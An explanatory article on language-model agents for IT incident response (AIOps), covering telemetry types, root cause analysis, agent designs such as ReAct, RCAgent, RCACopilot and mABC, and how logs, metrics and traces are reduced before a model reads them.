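# Language-model agents in IT operations (AIOps): how telemetry feeds their decisions and exposes them to attack

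## IT operations, telemetry and language models: the background

An AIOps agent is a language-model system that investigates faults in other computer systems. It reads the records that a running service produces about itself, looks for the cause of the fault, and then proposes or carries out a repair. Engineers have long done this work by hand, using the same records. The term AIOps, short for "artificial intelligence for IT operations", predates today's language models. An agent differs from earlier AIOps software in that it chooses its next step based on what it has found so far, rather than following a fixed pipeline.

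### From alert to repair

A shop's website usually consists of many small programs, which engineers call microservices. One shows the catalogue, another holds the basket, another takes the payment, and they call one another over a network. Teams can release a new version of their own service without waiting for anyone else, but a fault in one service can affect others. In their survey of the field, *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out that a timeout on a customer's screen can start in application code, in a service further down the chain, in a deployment, in a network policy, or in the way services retry failed calls.

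Operations engineers, whom many companies call site reliability engineers (SREs), keep such a system running. They work to a performance target called a service-level objective (SLO), such as 95% of checkout requests finishing within one second. An incident is a period in which a service misses such a target or is at real risk of missing it.

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) divides the standard life of an incident into four stages. In detection, a monitoring tool or a customer picks up odd behaviour. In triage, engineers judge how serious it is and assign it to a team. In diagnosis, that team works out what went wrong. In mitigation, the team makes a change that restores the service, such as a restart, a return to the previous version (a rollback) or an edit to the configuration. The change itself is also commonly called remediation. Zhao and colleagues divide the same work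 into six stages, separating the search for the faulty component from the explanation of the fault and adding a last stage in which the team uses the outcome to improve procedures and tests.

Real incidents are messier than either list. *Incident Response*, a chapter of Google's workbook for SREs, describes one in Google's Kubernetes Engine, where customers run their software on groups of machines called clusters. One morning an automatic test paged the on-call engineer because nobody could create new clusters in several zones. The startup logs contained an error about signing a certificate. Engineers checked the network, the available resources and the signing process, and each seemed to work. A senior colleague compared the timing of the alerts with that day's release and ruled it out as the cause. Then a security engineer noticed that the signing program was not starting at all, because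 the copy that the clusters downloaded looked corrupt. The team blamed an outside supplier, Docker, and spent more than an hour on workarounds before someone found that the corrupt copy was in Google's own mirror. Deleting it ended the outage. Cluster creation in Europe had failed for six hours and forty minutes, 41 people had joined the chat channel, and six teams had sent their on-call engineers.

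With that many people involved, someone has to coordinate them. Google borrows its structure from a system that firefighters set up in 1968. An incident commander directs the response, an operations lead applies the technical fixes, and a communications lead keeps everyone else informed. Google's rule is to stop the damage before looking for the cause. It recommends "generic mitigations", such as rolling back a recent release if the trouble began with it, or steering traffic away from a failing region. These are blunt and can disrupt other things, but a responder can apply them before anyone understands the fault.

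### A payment service runs out of memory

Zhao and colleagues briefly describe a smaller incident, retold here with some invented times and figures. At 14:00 a team releases a new version of the payment service. It keeps objects it may need again in a cache in memory, but the cache has no size limit, so memory fills up. The program then pauses more often and for longer to look for memory it can free, a process called garbage collection. Payment calls hang during these pauses. The checkout service waits two seconds for an answer, then gives up and tries again, which sends extra calls to a payment service that is already slow. By 14:30 checkout is so slow that it misses its target, and an engineer is alerted.

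The slow checkout is a symptom, a sign that something is wrong. The impact is the harm to users or the business, here the orders that customers abandon. The root cause is the cache setting in the new release. Zhao and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest condition in the causal chain under investigation that an operator could have acted on. Root cause analysis (RCA) traces an incident from its symptoms back to that condition. The definition is practical. One could always go further back and ask why no reviewer caught the missing limit, but the engineer on call at half past two can do nothing about that. The root cause is not always in the component with the strangest readings, because retries can make a service affected by the fault look worse than the one where it began. Some incidents also have several causes, each of which someone could have acted on.

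Distinguishing the symptom from the cause matters because a repair aimed at the symptom can get checkout working for a while without fixing the underlying problem. Restarting the payment service empties its memory and lowers latency, but then the cache starts to fill again. Rolling back the release removes the cause. Even then, the incident is over only when latency and the queues of waiting work have returned to an acceptable level.

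In 2017, Google engineers misdiagnosed a problem with a release of Google Assistant that fetched voice-recognition files fifty times as often as it should have. They attributed the extra traffic to a known bug, raised the limit on requests, saw the errors stop, and continued the rollout. By that weekend, half of all requests from Google Home users were failing. The team stopped the disruption three times, and could prevent a fourth only by finding the root cause.

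### Logs, metrics, traces and alerts

Telemetry is the data that a running system produces about itself. It comes in three main forms. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for this data, defines each of them in its *Observability primer*. The examples below are invented and come from the payment incident.

A log is a message with a time on it, which a program writes when something happens:

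```
14:27:41  WARN  payment-7  garbage collection pause 2,140 ms, memory 89% full
```

A log message like this is the most explicit evidence an investigator gets, because it names a component, a time and an event in nearly plain language. It does not show whether the pause was rare or frequent, or which customers were waiting at the time. OpenTelemetry notes that a log message may not belong to any particular request and usually lacks context such as where the call came from. Logs also contain only what a programmer thought to record. They were insufficient in both Google incidents, and in the second the developers had to add more logging to their next release to understand the errors.

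A metric is a number measured over time:

```
payment memory in use    14:00  41%    14:10  58%    14:20  77%    14:30  93%
```

Metrics are good for showing how large a value is and when it began to change. The row above shows that memory has climbed steadily since 14:00, which is hard to see in log lines. But a metric combines many events into one figure, so it cannot show what happened to a single order, and this one does not show what is filling the memory. Gaps in the readings are also ambiguous. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* that systems often lose metric data in transmission or storage, and that a missing value need not mean that anything is wrong with the service.

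A trace follows one request through all the services that handle it. Each piece of work along the way is a span, and the spans nest:

```
POST /checkout                      4,310 ms
  checkout -> payment, attempt 1    2,000 ms   timed out
  checkout -> payment, attempt 2    2,000 ms   timed out
  checkout -> payment, attempt 3      270 ms   ok
```

The trace shows where the time went. For 4.3 seconds, checkout did almost nothing but wait for payment, which it called three times for one order. The trace does not show why payment was slow or how many other requests were slow. Systems also tend to keep only a sample of their traces, so the one an engineer wants may be missing.

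An alert is a notice that a monitoring tool raises when telemetry crosses a rule or looks abnormal:

```
14:31  PAGE  checkout: slowest 5% of requests above 4 s for 5 minutes (target 1 s)
```

An alert indicates only that somebody should investigate. This one names checkout, where the symptom appeared, so an engineer who relied on it alone would start in the wrong service. A single fault can also set off alerts in every service that depends on the faulty one, so part of triage is working out which alerts belong to the same incident.

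None of the four is enough alone. The metric dates the start of the trouble, the trace points from checkout to payment, and the log supplies the mechanism. Joining them takes care, because clocks on different machines disagree and the same component may go by different names in different tools. As Zhao and colleagues put it, more or less, no amount of reasoning recovers what nobody measured; an investigator has to take another measurement or admit that the evidence fits more than one explanation. (All this assumes that the records are honest, which they may not be.)

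### The other records

The telemetry above contains no record of a new release, so the investigator checks the deployment history, which lists who released which version of each service and when. The payment release at 14:00 coincides with the first rise in memory, which is strong reason to suspect the release but not yet proof. In the Kubernetes outage, the same comparison ruled out that day's release. The configuration, which contains each service's settings, would show a cache without a size limit. A service map shows which services call which, and therefore which ones a failure in payment could affect.

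The remaining records are prose. A ticket is a running record of what someone reported, who took on the problem and what they tried. After a serious incident, the engineers usually write a fuller report. Tran and colleagues argue that these reports preserve information that telemetry often leaves out, including how services interact, how the incident affected customers and how the engineers reasoned. A runbook is a written procedure for handling a known kind of incident. A runbook for slow payments might begin with a restart, which in this case delays the problem without fixing it. Zhao and colleagues warn that a procedure that worked in the past can become unsafe once the system has changed.

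Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, write that over the last decade telemetry, tickets, runbooks, dashboards and configuration have grown faster than the teams who maintain them. The information an engineer needs often exists, they say, but is scattered across several tools under inconsistent names. Much incident work is therefore searching and reading, which language models can help with.

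### Language models, tool calls and context windows

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Further training makes it answer questions and follow instructions. By itself it produces only text, so it cannot look anything up in a live system, and its training ended before the incident it is asked about began. It can query and act on live systems through tool calls, which are requests to run a function, such as a log query or a shell command. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, explains that the application's developer specifies which operations exist, the model decides when to request one, other software runs it, and the result goes back into the conversation. The surrounding software therefore determines what the model can access or change in an operations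 team's systems.

The result of each call goes into the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the far larger body of text the model was trained on. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Claude Fable 5.2 has room for a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and 200,000 tokens come to about 500 pages. Large systems produce more telemetry than that. Zhang and colleagues describe systems with thousands of metrics that produce new data points every second, and one thousand metrics read once a second produce 3.6 million numbers an hour. An engineer, a fixed program or the model itself, through its tool calls, therefore has to select what the model reads.

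### What "AIOps" has meant

Gartner, a research and advisory company, introduced the term "AIOps" in 2016, originally as short for "algorithmic IT operations". Fletcher (2020), in *AIOps Platforms (Gartner)*, records the change to "artificial intelligence". In an early explanation, Gartner (2017) traced the idea to "IT operations analytics", the use of big-data tools on monitoring data. It said that an AIOps platform typically processes event streams from monitoring tools, exchanges information with ticketing software, and may also trigger automated fixes. The same document said that a main obstacle for buyers was separating "marketing jargon" from actual capability.

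The Gartner definition quoted in Cisco's *What Is AIOps?* is more specific. It includes anomaly detection (learning what normal readings look like and flagging departures), event correlation (grouping notices that seem to belong together) and determining causes, so diagnosis was an early goal. The methods were statistical, and Zhang and colleagues describe their limits. Engineers had to do laborious work to prepare data, especially free text such as logs, before a model could use it. A model trained on one system did badly on another, or on the same system after a small change. Each model did only one task. Automatic repair mostly stopped at routing the incident to a team or recommending a solution.

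In the payment incident, software of that generation could have flagged the memory curve and perhaps grouped the alerts, but an engineer would still have had to connect them to the release. Researchers then added the service map so that a program could follow a disturbance from one service to the next, though most such programs still passed a fixed input to a fixed model. Language models could read logs, tickets and runbooks without much preparation, and early work used them on text alone. One study that Zhao and colleagues review tested recommendations based on the titles and summaries of more than 40,000 incidents at Microsoft. Later systems could also call tools, which let them query the traces after seeing the latency, then check the deployment history because of what the traces showed.

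The meaning of "AIOps" has changed with the technology, but not everyone has adopted the new meaning. In CyberWire's podcast interview *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), the security researcher Dario Pasquini says that AIOps in 2016 was mainly machine learning for anomaly detection, and that today it is mainly agents that support or replace the people who respond to incidents. Bilal and colleagues use the term for AI-supported operations in general and add "agentic" when they mean agents. In *Agent System Operations* (2026), Wang, Pei and colleagues reserve "AIOps" for machine learning, and call the use of agents to maintain ordinary systems "AgenticOps" and the maintenance of the agents themselves "AgentOps".

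Gartner coined the term "AIOps" but has largely stopped using it. According to Bailey's *How IBM Cloud Pak for AIOps delivers unified operations management*, Gartner renamed its category of AIOps platforms "event intelligence solutions" to direct attention to a narrower set of uses. Vendors have been slower to drop the term, and Gartner Peer Insights' *Event Intelligence Solutions Reviews and Ratings* still lists products called PagerDuty AIOps, Dell AIOps and IBM Cloud Pak for AIOps under the new heading. Gartner has a separate category, "AI site reliability engineering tooling", for newer tools that automate parts of incident response. It forecasts that 85% of enterprises will use such tools by 2029, up from less than 5% in 2025, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Gartner names Komodor key vendor in AI SRE tooling* (2026).

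## What makes an AIOps system an agent

An AIOps agent works in a loop in which it runs a query, reads the result and uses it to decide whether to run another query, make a repair or stop. When checkout is slow, for example, the agent will query payment next if its first query shows that checkout is waiting for payment, or the database if the first query shows that the database is slow. A pipeline instead collects a fixed set of telemetry for every incident, passes it to a fixed model and returns a score or an explanation.

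Zhao and colleagues treat this return from decision to observation as what makes a system an agent, and they do not consider fluent language enough. A program that writes a convincing incident summary from data somebody else selected is a useful assistant, but it has not investigated the incident itself.

They sort operations software into three generations. The first consists of detectors that score telemetry, and the second of programs that also use the service map. In both, a developer fixes the input and the model in advance. Agents are the third generation, but the older methods remain useful. Scoring thousands of metrics every second with a language model takes a lot of compute, so lighter detectors still do that work, and an agent can call a graph algorithm as one of its tools. The ambition behind agents is also older than language models. Bilal and colleagues connect it to autonomic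 computing, an earlier vision of systems that configure, repair and protect themselves.

### A test and a decision rule

Zhao and colleagues count a system as agentic if it has at least two of four properties:

- an explicit operational goal
- a record of the investigation, or of competing hypotheses, that persists from step to step
- repeated selection of observations or tools
- a decision to stop, escalate or act that depends on new evidence

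Read literally, this test would admit a ticket assistant that has a goal and a file of saved notes but never chooses a query. Bilal and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires an agentic system to keep state across steps, select tools or actions, and execute plans of several steps, possibly with human approval at some of them. In practice, the main distinction is whether a system selects its own observations. Zhao and colleagues use this criterion in their audit of 22 systems built on language models to separate systems that investigate from fixed pipelines.

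They also write the agent's choice as a formula:

```
d_t ~ π(B_t, O_0:t, G_t, K_t, T, P)
```

| Symbol | Meaning | Example from the payment incident |
|---|---|---|
| d_t | the decision at time t: a query, a test, an action, an escalation or a stop | read payment's memory use since 13:30 |
| π | the procedure that turns everything in the brackets into a decision | a language model and the software around it |
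| B_t | the agent's current view of the candidate causes | a bad release, a surge of customers, a network fault |
| O_0:t | everything observed from the start up to time t | the alert and one trace |
| G_t | the service map as it stands at time t | checkout calls payment |
| K_t | operational knowledge | the runbook for slow payments, old tickets |
| T | the catalogue of tools, each with defined inputs | log query, metric query, rollback |
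| P | the organisation's policies and permissions | reading is free, a rollback needs approval |

The sign "~" means that the decision is drawn from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same incident can take different paths. If the decision is an action that changes the system, it must also belong to the set of actions that the agent may take without a new human decision. The size of that set determines the agent's authority level. The set does not grow when more evidence makes the agent surer of the cause.

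The formula does not specify how to build an agent, and B_t need not be a table of probabilities. In *RCAgent* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), an agent for Alibaba Cloud, the record of the investigation is text. The software adds each thought, action and result to the prompt, and the model rereads it all before the next step. A pipeline differs from an agent because a developer sets its sequence of queries before the incident, and nothing in O_0:t can change it.

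### The loop in the payment incident

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues reviewed existing systems in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* and found three ways an agent is started. An alert can start it, for example when the number of failed page requests passes a threshold. A person can start it through a ticket or a chat message. It can also run on a schedule, looking for faults without waiting for a sign of trouble. Microsoft describes its Azure SRE Agent as observing production systems continuously, which is close to the third arrangement. How the agent is started determines what information it has at the beginning of its investigation. An alert gives it a component and a time, a ticket may give it only a customer's complaint, and a schedule gives it none of these.

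The 14:31 alert in the payment incident starts the agent and names checkout. The investigation might then run as follows (the queries, like the earlier figures, are invented).

| | Query | Result | Candidate causes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | traces of slow checkout requests | almost all the time goes on waiting for payment, with up to three calls per order | a fault in payment, a surge of customers, or a network fault between the two services |
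| 2 | payment's memory use and incoming calls | memory has climbed since 14:00; calls began to rise only at 14:20 | a surge is unlikely, since the extra calls look like retries |
| 3 | payment's logs | garbage collection pauses of more than two seconds | a network fault is unlikely; something is filling the memory |
| 4 | deployment history | a new version of payment at 14:00 | the release is the main suspect |
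| 5 | difference in configuration between the two versions | a cache without a size limit | the release explains every symptom so far |

The second query shows that payment is receiving more calls than usual, but its memory began to fill twenty minutes before the calls increased. That order is evidence against a rise in customers as the cause. A careless agent that blamed the extra customers anyway would recommend more capacity, which would help for a while but leave the fault in place. Zhao and colleagues recommend that an agent record, for each candidate cause, the evidence for and against it, the symptoms it leaves unexplained, and the observation that would best distinguish it from the other candidates. In this case, that observation was when memory use and calls each began to rise.

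The agent also has to decide when to stop. It can report a cause, or escalate to a person if the evidence does not distinguish between the remaining candidates. To report a cause in RCAgent, the model calls a tool named "finalize" when it judges that it has enough evidence. Models sometimes call it too soon, so the surrounding software returns an error message if the model tries to finish without a thorough investigation. The software also returns an error message if the model repeats a query with the same inputs.

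Zhao and colleagues write that a good report separates what the agent observed (with source and time), what it inferred and with what confidence, which queries are still worth running, and what change it proposes. In the payment incident, the agent would name the cache setting in its report and propose a rollback. Pasquini and colleagues note that the report may go to an engineer or to a second agent that makes the repair. After a repair, the loop has to run again to check that the service has recovered.

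### Four planes and what fails in each

Zhao and colleagues drew on published systems to assemble a reference architecture of the parts such an agent needs. It has four "planes", or layers with separate jobs.

The evidence plane connects the agent to telemetry, the service map, code, configuration, deployments and runbooks, and turns raw records into statements about a particular component at a particular time. When the evidence plane is weak, the agent reasons from records that do not belong together. It might read the memory usage of a test copy of the payment service, or compare today's latency with a log from before the release, and then reason correctly to a conclusion that does not apply to the real system.

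The cognitive plane contains the agent's picture of the system, its candidate causes, its memory of earlier incidents and a planner that picks the next query. An agent with a weak cognitive plane settles on the first plausible explanation. Google's engineers did the same when they blamed Docker for the Kubernetes outage.

The tool plane stands between the model and the live systems. It offers defined operations of three types (read, test and write), and a broker checks the inputs, enforces budgets and logs each call. If a developer gives the model an open command line instead, the model can bypass policy and audit. Open-ended tools can also make the agent less effective. RCAgent's query tools accept only simple inputs, such as the identifier of a failed job. When Wang and colleagues replaced them with direct database and log queries, the share of invalid actions rose from about 8% to 71%,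 and the share of investigations that finished within 15 steps fell from 99% to 66%. They used Vicuna-13B, a small model from 2023. Current models write far better database queries, so the effect is probably smaller today, but an open command line still lets a model bypass policy and audit, however capable it is.

The assurance plane looks for contradictions in the diagnosis, checks that the conditions for a change hold, obtains approval and decides when to undo the change. Human responders take part in this work. Without the assurance plane, a wrong diagnosis leads directly to an unsafe change. An agent could also restart the payment service, receive a reply that the restart succeeded, and close the incident. The reply would be true, but the cache might already be filling again. Confirming that the service has recovered requires checking it against its performance target.

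### Common designs

Most existing agentic systems follow a loop called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", according to *RIVA* (2026), which tests agents on detecting unwanted configuration changes. The model writes a short thought about what it needs to know, names a tool and its inputs, receives the result as an "observation", and repeats this until it writes a final answer. *ReAct* (2022) introduced the loop as a general method, not one specific to IT operations. Earlier systems had models reason step by step or predict actions, but rarely both. In its tests, a model with access to Wikipedia was better at answering multi-step questions and verifying claims when it reasoned and acted than when it only acted.

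ReAct leaves almost everything to the model. Its loop doesn't require the model to keep several hypotheses open or follow the team's procedure, and an early mistake stays in the prompt and affects later steps. According to the project page for Microsoft's *FLASH*, an agent that follows each instruction correctly 85% of the time completes a five-step task only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). This assumes that a single mistake ruins the task. An agent that notices an odd result and goes back would do better, which is part of the case for a loop, but the general concern about compounding errors is fair.

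*FLASH* (Zhang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) presents Flash, an agent for recurring incidents that adds two things to the loop. The first is "status supervision", in which the software works out which stage the procedure has reached and gives the model only the instructions for that stage. The second is "hindsight", in which a language model writes lessons from past failures and the agent consults them when it reflects on its next step. Zhang and colleagues report that Flash was on average 13.2% more accurate than the best existing agents on 250 real Microsoft incidents. Zhao and colleagues point out that the tools in this evaluation returned prepared outputs instead of querying live systems.

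Other designs tie the model more tightly to a procedure. StepFly, presented in *Agentic Troubleshooting Guide Automation for Incident Management* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025), turns a written troubleshooting guide into a graph of steps and then executes it, according to Bharadwaj and Tu's *Agentic Observability* (2026). *Debugging the Debuggers* (2026) describes diagnosis agents at Microsoft that retrieve alerts, dependency graphs and records of past incidents, then propose a repair through a structured workflow. When a run fails, engineers often review what the agent retrieved, adjust the prompt and restart it by hand. A tighter procedure leaves the model fewer choices, and at some point it is no longer useful to call the system an agent.

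Memory is the next common addition. RCACopilot, a Microsoft system by Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, looks up old incidents that resemble the new one. It converts the diagnostic text of each incident into a list of numbers, measures the distance between the lists, and discounts older incidents:

```
similarity(a, b) = 1 / (1 + distance(a, b)) × e^(−0.3 × |date of a − date of b|)
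```

If the dates count days, an incident with identical text scores 1 on the same day and about 0.05 ten days later. Chen and colleagues discounted older incidents this steeply because they studied a year of incidents in Microsoft's email service and found that about 94% of the recurring ones came back within 20 days. RCACopilot takes the five most similar incidents, each from a different category of cause, and prompts the model to pick the one that shares a cause with the new incident. The model can also answer "Unseen incident", which is important because a quarter of the 653 incidents were the first of their category.

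This kind of retrieval can also mislead an agent, because a stored repair can go out of date just as a runbook can, and the agent can retrieve an old wrong diagnosis as support for a new one. Zhao and colleagues therefore want stored cases to carry a verified outcome and an expiry date. They also refuse to call retrieval "learning", and found no study in which an agent's memory made a later incident easier to resolve.

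Finally, a developer can divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions and tools. IRCopilot, another system that Bharadwaj and Tu review, has a planner, a generator, an analyst and a reflector. In RCAgent, a controller runs the investigation and calls two "expert agents" as tools. One reads logs, and the other reads a code file, suggests related files, and continues until it finds nothing more of interest. Zhao and colleagues think a division is justified when the agents differ in their data, tools, permissions or duty to check one another. A read-only investigator and a separate repair agent meet that standard, since the investigator cannot change anything by mistake.

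### Three hard cases

RCACopilot shows that a pipeline can take different paths depending on the evidence. Its first stage is a set of handlers, one for each type of alert, which engineers write in advance. Each handler is a decision tree. It may check a database to see whether the problem is already known and, if so, suggest the recorded repair. If not, it runs a script that groups the program's threads by what they are stuck on, and the type of error found determines the next step. It can also narrow the search from a group of servers to a single machine. The language model runs only after the handler has finished. It condenses the collected data to about 120 words, picks a category of cause and explains its choice, which an engineer then reviews.

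One incident in the paper shows how the work is divided. An alert reported that a mail server could not connect to a "front door" server, and the error log recorded only that no such host was known. The handler had also counted network sockets, the numbered connection points that programs use. There were 15,276 of one type, 14,923 of them held by a single process, and the machine had run out. An engineer had put the socket query in the handler, so the model did not have to come up with it.

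RCACopilot as a whole arguably passes the two-of-four test, because it has a goal and selects queries according to earlier results. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless class it as an assistant that gives advice, because its data collection is predefined. Their classification is better, because an agent has to select its queries during the incident, a condition missing from the test. In RCACopilot, engineers decided every branch beforehand. This makes the collection stage predictable, and Microsoft has used it for more than four years, across 30 teams. It is a disadvantage when an incident needs a query that nobody foresaw.

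RCAgent is clearly an agent. Its model receives a task description and a list of tools, with no example investigations to copy, and decides for itself what to query and when to finish. Alibaba used it on failed data-processing jobs that its existing rules could not explain, where a prewritten tree would be of little use. If RCAgent judges that the platform, not the customer, is responsible, the job goes to the engineers with the diagnosis. This freedom makes the system less reliable. In its standard setting, the model always picks the most probable next word. When Wang and colleagues let it choose more randomly, the share of invalid actions rose from 8% to 45%. They limited the randomness to the end of the investigation, where the model produces several versions of the ending and the software combines them.

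The hardest case is *mABC* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which has seven agents, each with one task: ranking alerts, scheduling the work, collecting data, tracing dependencies, estimating which components have failed, mapping the faults or proposing a repair. After any agent answers a question, the others may call a vote on the answer. Each vote is weighted by the product of the agent's activity and expertise scores, and a motion passes if it has at least half the total weight behind it and enough agents take part. In the paper's example, one agent gives a component a 90% probability of failure and another challenges this. Five agents vote for the estimate, one votes against it and one abstains. The supporters hold 6.33 of the 9.2 points of weight, or 69%, so the estimate stands.

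A vote of this kind adds no evidence. The voters see the question, the answer and the reasons for the challenge, and their instructions tell them to vote without giving reasons. In each experiment the agents also run on the same underlying model, so they are likely to share its mistakes. The expertise score does not correct for this, because it rises when an agent's vote matches the outcome of the ballot, whether or not that outcome was right. Voting did help in tests, presumably because it catches careless errors. Without it, the score for finding root causes fell from 54.4 to 44.8 on one data set. But voting would not catch an error that all seven agents share. If they all see the rising number of calls to payment and wrongly conclude that customer traffic has surged, they will vote unanimously for the wrong answer. Checking the deployment history would be more useful in that case than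 holding the vote.

For this reason Zhao and colleagues rightly hold that several models do not by themselves make an agent, but their classification of mABC as a fixed workflow over supplied evidence is doubtful. According to the mABC paper, the scheduler checks after each task whether the cause is known and, if not, creates new tasks. The data collector then fetches readings for the component and period that the scheduler specifies, and the agents use a ReAct loop of up to 20 steps whenever they need more information. mABC therefore selects evidence during the incident. Its data came from recorded incidents, but so did the data in OpenRCA, a benchmark whose agents Zhao and colleagues count as investigators. On the published description, mABC is an agent because of its scheduler. Without it, seven models would vote on whatever data they were given. By contrast, when Wang and colleagues removed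 RCAgent's two expert agents, its diagnoses got worse, but its controller still chose every query.

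## How telemetry reaches the agent and becomes evidence

In the payment incident, the payment service writes a log line at 14:27:41 about a garbage collection pause. That line passes through several programs before an agent can use it, and most of them discard or condense data to save money and space. The table traces that line and the other telemetry from the same half hour. The figures in this example are again invented.

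| Stage | What happens | How evidence can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Emission | payment writes a line when a pause ends | no programmer wrote a message for the event that matters |
| Sampling | the tracing software keeps one request in a hundred | it drops the requests that failed |
| Storage | a collector sends the data to a database, which averages older metrics | the line arrives late, or a short spike vanishes into an average |
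| Query | the agent requests payment's warnings since 14:00 | the service has a different name in the log database |
| Reduction | a program turns thousands of similar lines into one pattern and a count | a rare line drops out |
| Prompt | the result joins the model's context window | the decisive fact sits among thousands of irrelevant ones |

Telemetry can be reduced before an investigation or during it. An agent can correct a bad query by running another, but it cannot recover a trace that the sampling software dropped at a rate an engineer chose long before the incident. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, observed an agent whose model wrote its own analysis code during the investigation. It often failed to examine all the files and tended to settle on the first anomaly it detected. For their own agent, they ran fixed rules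 over the metrics in advance so that every investigation started from the same evidence, but a fixed rule makes the same omission every time.

### More data than a model can read

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), a public set of test cases for root cause analysis, contains 335 failures from three enterprise systems and over 68 GB of logs, metrics and traces. That allows a rough estimate of how much an agent would have to read per failure:

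```
68 GB / 335 failures          ≈ 200 MB per failure
200 MB / 4 bytes per token    ≈ 50 million tokens per failure
50 million / 1 million        ≈ 50 full context windows
```

The estimate assumes that the data divides evenly among the failures and that a token covers four bytes, a rule of thumb for English prose. Telemetry contains many long numbers and identifiers, which usually take more tokens, so the true token count is probably higher. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, so reading all the data once, in fifty instalments of a million tokens, would cost about $500 per failure. According to Anthropic, the context window also has to hold the model's output and reasoning.

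Gopal and Krishnan arrived at a much larger figure, roughly 2 GB for each half-hour window, or some 500 million tokens. At that size, OpenRCA's roughly 300 windows would total about 600 GB, so the two figures cannot describe the same stored bytes. Gopal and Krishnan's extraction may repeat or expand some of the data. Either way, the telemetry is far too large for the model's context window.

Much of this data is repetitive. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) cites studies in which 80% to 90% of log data was boilerplate, such as field names, headers and unchanged attributes. But removing 90% of 50 million tokens still leaves five million. Even with a larger context window, the agent would need to select data, because a model can overlook a fact in its context. Zhao and colleagues list this "context overload" among the ways agents fail, with repeated broad queries and unstable answers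 as signs.

### Logs become templates and counts

Three log lines from the payment service might read:

```
14:27:41  WARN  payment-7  garbage collection pause 2,140 ms, memory 89% full
14:27:52  WARN  payment-7  garbage collection pause 2,310 ms, memory 90% full
14:28:03  WARN  payment-3  garbage collection pause 1,980 ms, memory 88% full
```

A log parser separates the words that stay the same from the values that change. The fixed part is the template, here "garbage collection pause <number> ms, memory <number>% full", and the values are its parameters. Once every line has a template, a program can count how often each one occurs and compare two periods:

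| Template | 13:30–14:00 | 14:00–14:30 |
|---|---|---|
| payment accepted for order <id> | 41,200 | 38,900 |
| garbage collection pause <number> ms, memory <number>% full | 12 | 640 |
| cache started, size limit <value> | 0 | 8 |

Some 80,000 log lines are now three rows. The counts draw attention to the pauses, which are a symptom. The last row contains the cause. It represents only eight lines because each of the eight copies of the service starts its cache once. The row is useless without its parameter, because the important fact is that the value is "none". A program that passed on only the most frequent templates, or dropped the parameters, would have removed the best evidence in the logs.

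*LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on log analysis with language models, reports that the most useful events for a diagnosis are often rare or buried in high-volume background messages, and that the boundary between template and value is ambiguous. For example, a parser may have to decide whether "payment-7" is a fixed name or one of many values. Language models can help because they recognise what a new message means, whereas older parsers relied on patterns in the messages they had already processed. Some systems skip parsing and give the model raw or lightly cleaned lines, which preserves the wording but saves much less space than parsing.

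Templates also depend on the software version. Suppose the next release of payment shortens the message to "GC pause 2140ms heap=89%". The old template's count falls to zero and a new template appears, so an agent could wrongly conclude that the pauses have stopped and something unfamiliar has begun. Zhao and colleagues therefore want the software version stored with the evidence, so that the agent does not mistake a change of wording for a change of behaviour.

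### Metrics become scores and traces become paths

Most metric readings during an incident are normal, and a program can discard them. In Gopal and Krishnan's pipeline, a language model looks at summary statistics for each metric and assigns it one of four rules for what counts as abnormal: a value above the day's 95th percentile, a value below the 5th percentile, any value other than zero, or a change faster than a set rate. The payment service's memory use would get the first rule, and its number of running copies would get the second. A script then applies the rules and passes on only the abnormal rows.

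Percentile rules take little compute but are crude. About 5% of a day's readings lie above the 95th percentile, so a metric read once a minute yields about 72 abnormal minutes a day even if nothing is wrong. A long fault also raises its own threshold, because the threshold is calculated from the same day's readings. A threshold that suits one machine can also be wrong for another. In one of Gopal and Krishnan's cases, a shopping-cart service was losing network packets and resending them. The reduced data had 253 abnormal rows for that service, but none were about resent packets. The whole group of machines shared one threshold for that metric, and it flagged a machine that the service wasn't running on.

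Averaging is another common way to reduce telemetry, and it can hide a fault that affects a minority of users. If 95% of checkout requests take 0.2 seconds and 5% take 4.3 seconds, the average is about 0.4 seconds, which looks healthy. Engineers therefore usually set targets and alerts on the slowest few per cent of requests.

A program can reduce traces by grouping requests that took the same route through the services and keeping only the slow or failing routes. The result for checkout might be a single line: in 312 of 400 sampled requests, the first call to payment timed out after two seconds. Covering many requests matters because a single trace can be misleading. RCLAgent, an earlier agent that Gopal and Krishnan tested, follows only the trace whose duration is furthest from normal. It named the right component in 8 of 70 cases, and Gopal and Krishnan found that the longest trace often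 did not lead to the root cause.

### What detectors do and what the model adds

Specialised detectors are still cheaper than language models for scoring metrics. According to Zhao and colleagues, using language models to find anomalies directly in logs or metrics has brought mixed gains at high cost. More practical designs use the model to write rules for a cheap detector or to narrow what the detector examines. Bilal and colleagues similarly argue for programs that trace cause and effect through the service map, because these take less computing power than a language model and produce results that an engineer can inspect.

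Gopal and Krishnan ranked components by their largest deviation from normal, without a language model. When they used the correct answer to tell the program which type of metric to look at, the faulty component was among the top three in 64.3% of 70 cases. Without that hint the share was 14.3%, about what guessing would give. Four more elaborate algorithms for discovering causes did worse than the simple ranking, even with the hint. Most of the difficulty was therefore in knowing which measurements were relevant, and detectors lack that knowledge.

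Zhao and colleagues expect language models to be useful for that kind of selection: interpreting an alert, choosing a period, connecting a symptom to a release or a runbook, and picking the next analysis. They also cite comparisons on production systems in which much of the agents' advantage was attributed to the evidence they gathered. The advantage was much smaller when inputs were identical.

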